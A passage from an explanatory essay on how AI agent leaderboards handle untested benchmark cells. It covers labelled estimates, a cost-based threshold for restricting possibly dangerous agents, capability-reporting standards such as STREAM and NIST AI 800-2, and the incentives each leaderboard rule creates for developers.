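The blank doesn't help someone choosing an agent for browsing. The filled row makes A look five points better than B, as if both had been tested. The labelled estimate shows that A is only slightly more likely than B to be the better agent for browsing. The chance is about 64%, using the same bell-curve assumption and treating B's 40 as exact. A buyer who has to choose today could reasonably pick A if the prices are the same, but one who can wait should run a test. At HAL's average cost for Online Mind2Web, 100 browsing tasks would cost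 about $150.

Only measured scores are suitable for advertising. A developer that says "A completes 45% of browsing tasks" is reporting a test that nobody ran, even if the number later turns out to be right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of 17 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, judges several of the claims very probably correct but notes that a correct claim can still lack support from the evaluation offered for it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses the term "right-scaling the claim" for weakening a conclusion until the accessible evidence supports it. A's developer can advertise the coding and data-work scores and should say that browsing is untested.

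Rankings are harder, because a leaderboard with many gaps can rank very little without estimates. A has about an 86% chance of scoring above 30 on browsing, which would put its overall average above B's. A is therefore probably ahead, but a table filled with estimates would show A ahead without that uncertainty. In a grid as empty as HAL's, most of a typical agent's average would be estimated. A leaderboard should therefore show how many of each agent's scores were measured and keep a separate ranking for benchmarks that the agents share. Estimates for a model in a new scaffold need even wider intervals, because they can put two scaffolds in the wrong order.

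When the cell for a dangerous capability is blank, people are tempted to assume the agent is harmless. A low estimate is worse, because it looks like a reassuring test result and may discourage anyone from running the real test. The people deciding whether to release the agent need to know how likely it is to have the capability, which can only be estimated, and they need a rule for acting on that estimate.

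### How likely is likely enough

Suppose a company must decide whether to restrict an agent that might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Restricting an agent that lacks this capability causes a loss F, from missed sales and blocked legitimate work. Releasing an agent that has it without restrictions causes a loss M. If p is the probability that the agent has the capability, the expected losses are as follows.

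| Decision | Agent has the capability | Agent lacks it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as if it is capable | 0 | F | (1 − p)F |
| Act as if it is not | M | 0 | pM |

Acting as if the agent is capable costs less on average when

(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the company should restrict the agent when

p > F / (F + M).

With F = 10 and M = 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 0.09. If p is 0.2, restricting the agent has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and releasing it freely has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. The company should restrict the agent, even though the agent probably lacks the capability.

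A test that always gives the right answer would remove the remaining loss of 8. It is worth running if the loss from running it, including any loss from delay, is less than 8.

Few tests of dangerous capabilities are decisive, because an agent that has the capability can still fail through poor elicitation. Suppose a test never gives a false alarm but detects the capability only 90% of the time. If the agent fails, p drops from 0.2 to 0.02/0.82, or 0.024. That is below the threshold, so the company lifts the restrictions. The chance that the test missed the capability leaves an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2. The test reduces the expected loss from 8 to 2, so it is worth up to 6.

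A test that detects the capability only half the time is worth nothing here. If the agent failed it, p would be 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is still above 0.09, so the company would restrict the agent whatever the result. With these numbers, a test has to detect the capability more than 60% of the time to be worth running. A quick run in a weak scaffold may therefore waste money even if it costs very little.

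The costs are hard to estimate, but the company often doesn't need exact figures to decide. When p is 0.2, restricting the agent is right whenever M is more than four times F. Whose costs the company counts matters more. The company bears most of F, but the victims of an attack bear much of M. If it counts only its own share of M, say 30, its threshold rises to 10/40, or 0.25, and it would release the same agent without restrictions.

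An ordinary buyer, by contrast, usually loses more by hiring an incapable agent than by passing over a capable one. Suppose a buyer needs an agent that completes at least half of its browsing tasks, and would lose 100 by hiring one that can't and 20 by passing over one that can. Hiring then makes sense only if the agent has at least an 83% chance of meeting that standard. A's estimate implies about a 36% chance, which is far too low for this buyer but would easily justify precautions if browsing were dangerous. No single cut-off for calling A "capable" would suit both decisions, so the evaluator should publish the estimate and its interval and let readers set thresholds based on their own potential losses.

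### Treating a capability as present

Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model if that work didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

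In August, OpenAI took precautions without claiming to have shown that Astra had the capability. The decision rule can justify those precautions. If missing a Critical capability would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause, precautions make sense whenever the probability that the model has the capability is above about 1%. But if evaluators reported every model with a 1% probability as capable, they would be wrong 99 times in 100.

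The difference matters because other people will use the record for purposes of their own. A company shopping for a security agent could take "Critical" as a recommendation. Someone filling in a grid might enter a success that never happened, which would raise the estimates for similar models. The difference also affects what the developer should do next. If a precaution is based on suspicion, the model's failure on a series of well-designed tests can be a good reason to drop it. But if the model has already carried out the attack once, later failures don't show that it can't.

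The less a developer tests, the more easily it can say that it "cannot rule out" a capability. A developer that has run no tests could say this about any capability, and the phrase fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 90%. Readers learn much more if the developer also lists the tests it ran and the result that would have ruled the capability out.

### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist, written in consultation with 23 experts, for reports on whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Under STREAM, a developer should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern and what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. It should also identify the exact model version, describe the elicitation and any active safeguards, and give the number of runs and a measure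 of uncertainty. If some details are too sensitive to publish, an independent body can check them and issue a statement.

STREAM leaves some room for estimates because its checklist has an item for predictions about near-term performance, but no item covers an estimated score on a benchmark the developer didn't run.

The main US guidance, which is voluntary, is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The NIST centre that wrote the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Keller, Steed and Bergman, researchers at the centre, criticise current practice in *Accelerating AI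 Innovation Through Measurement Science*, writing that some results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting".

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors, qualifying claims, and keeping them within a benchmark's intended scope. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results, which would let outsiders estimate untested cells themselves and check other people's estimates.

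Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports qualifying claims and proposes additions, including a warning that a single run doesn't establish reliable capability. It also proposes that claims should depend on how people will use the agent. For example, 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks the agent's work but inadequate when nobody does.

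*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the configuration, any conflicts of interest and where the results may not generalize. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

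That interval applies to questions similar to the 100 in the test. An evaluator can't use it for a different benchmark, however many questions the model has answered. For an untested benchmark, the evaluator has to derive the interval by comparing earlier estimates with real scores, as in A's case. ISED doesn't cover estimates of this kind.

ISED's post is part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes. The network's own guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring and to acknowledge what they exclude, because the definition limits the claims they can make. It leaves agent evaluations to other documents, and it treats as an open question whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing power count as good practice.

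### How much developers report

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM criteria. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully satisfied in at least one report, another eight were only partly satisfied in any report, and seven were not satisfied in any.

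Individual tests did worse than that total suggests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

Two of the seven unmet criteria matter a lot for untested cells. No developer fully described its elicitation, so the tested configurations are partly unknown. None specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion, so readers can't tell whether another test would have mattered.

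The o3 report shows how a score can mislead when readers apply it to a similar test. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Anyone estimating the harder results from the easier ones would have predicted no difference between the models.

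Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one of the tests, the experts took a harder version than the model did. Even so, the added scores make it much easier to judge whether the results rule anything out.

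The three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison measures how far reporting was from the standard, not whether developers ignored it. The three people who wrote the study had also helped write STREAM. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, which suggests typical reporting was worse, but they think reporting has improved over the years. Reports on other risks or on 2026 models could look quite different.

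*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored a broader sample of 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside testers. Each report was scored on how fully it covered nine topics, from 0 for nothing to 2 for comprehensive. The overall average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on the limitations of the evaluation (1.30) and what the evaluators tested (1.25), and much lower on what access and resources the evaluators had (0.35). The lowest average, 0.15, was for process integrity, which includes who selected and paid the evaluators.

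A report could get full marks for saying that nobody had reviewed the evaluation, as long as it explained why. The same principle could apply to untested cells. A developer that marks a cell untested and explains why has reported it properly and should get credit.

### How each rule changes what developers test

Developers will respond to whichever rule a leaderboard adopts. In the earlier example, A has an unpublished browsing score of 30, and publishing it would give A an average of 60. The table shows A's average if the developer hides the score.

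| How the leaderboard treats the gap | A's average |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 75 |
| Uses the estimate of 45 | 65 |
| Uses the low end of the interval, 23 | 58 |
| Counts it as zero | 50 |

A developer does better by hiding the score under the first two rules and by publishing it under the other two. For a small developer that couldn't afford the test, using the low end of the interval is also less harsh than assigning a zero.

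For a dangerous capability, the leaderboard should instead use the high end of the interval, so that a developer has to run the test to show that its agent is less dangerous than that. Both defaults would penalize an agent built in a new way more than a close copy of an existing one, even if it were just as good, because unusual agents have wider intervals.

If leaderboards accepted estimates as scores, developers would stop running tests they expected to do badly on. Suppose the estimates are right on average and their errors have a standard deviation of nine points. A developer could run every benchmark privately and publish only the results that beat the estimates, using the estimates for the rest. It would gain about 3.6 points per benchmark on average. The estimates would then get worse, because they would be based on published scores that left out the disappointing results. Developers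 could also train their models for the few benchmarks that best predict the rest, which would raise every estimate.

If leaderboards accepted estimates, developers would probably skip the most expensive agent tests first, because that would save the most money. These are often the long tasks on which estimates are least reliable. Leaderboard operators could discourage this by paying to run a random sample of the estimated cells, so that developers couldn't rely on keeping an estimate that was too high.

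If developers face no penalty for leaving cells blank, they have an incentive to hide bad results that way. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that hid bad safety data. Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. McCaslin and colleagues also warn about a subtler gap, in which a developer reports dangerous-capability results only for the version of a model with safeguards on. The cell looks full, but the results for the model without safeguards are missing, and those matter if someone finds a way around the safeguards.

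### A record for agent A's browsing cell

A labelled estimate needs enough detail for a reader to judge it and for someone else to replace it. The agent, version numbers and date below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Untested. Nobody has run this cell, because of the cost |
| Claim | "A completes at least half of browsing tasks" is unproven |
| Configuration | Model version 2.1, scaffold version 1.4, medium effort, browser and terminal, 2 million tokens per task |
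| Measured score | None |
| Estimated score | 45% |
| 90% interval | 23% to 67% |
| Method | B's browsing score (40) plus A's lead on coding and data work (5). The interval uses BenchPress's errors on new models with one known score |
| Data date | Scores published by 1 October 2026 |
| Source of the estimate | The leaderboard's staff, who have no financial ties to either developer |
| Test that would replace it | 100 tasks drawn at random from the browsing benchmark, one attempt each in this configuration, for about $150 |

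The record applies only to this configuration. If A's developer changes the model or the scaffold, the new version needs its own record.

The proposed test would have a margin of error of about ten points, so it might not show whether A browses better than B, but it would still be much more precise than the estimate. Once someone has run the test, the new score goes in the "measured score" field and the status changes to "tested". The leaderboard's maintainers should keep the old estimate in the record's history. After replacing a few dozen estimates this way, they can count how many of the measured scores fell inside the 90% intervals and widen the intervals if too many fell outside.
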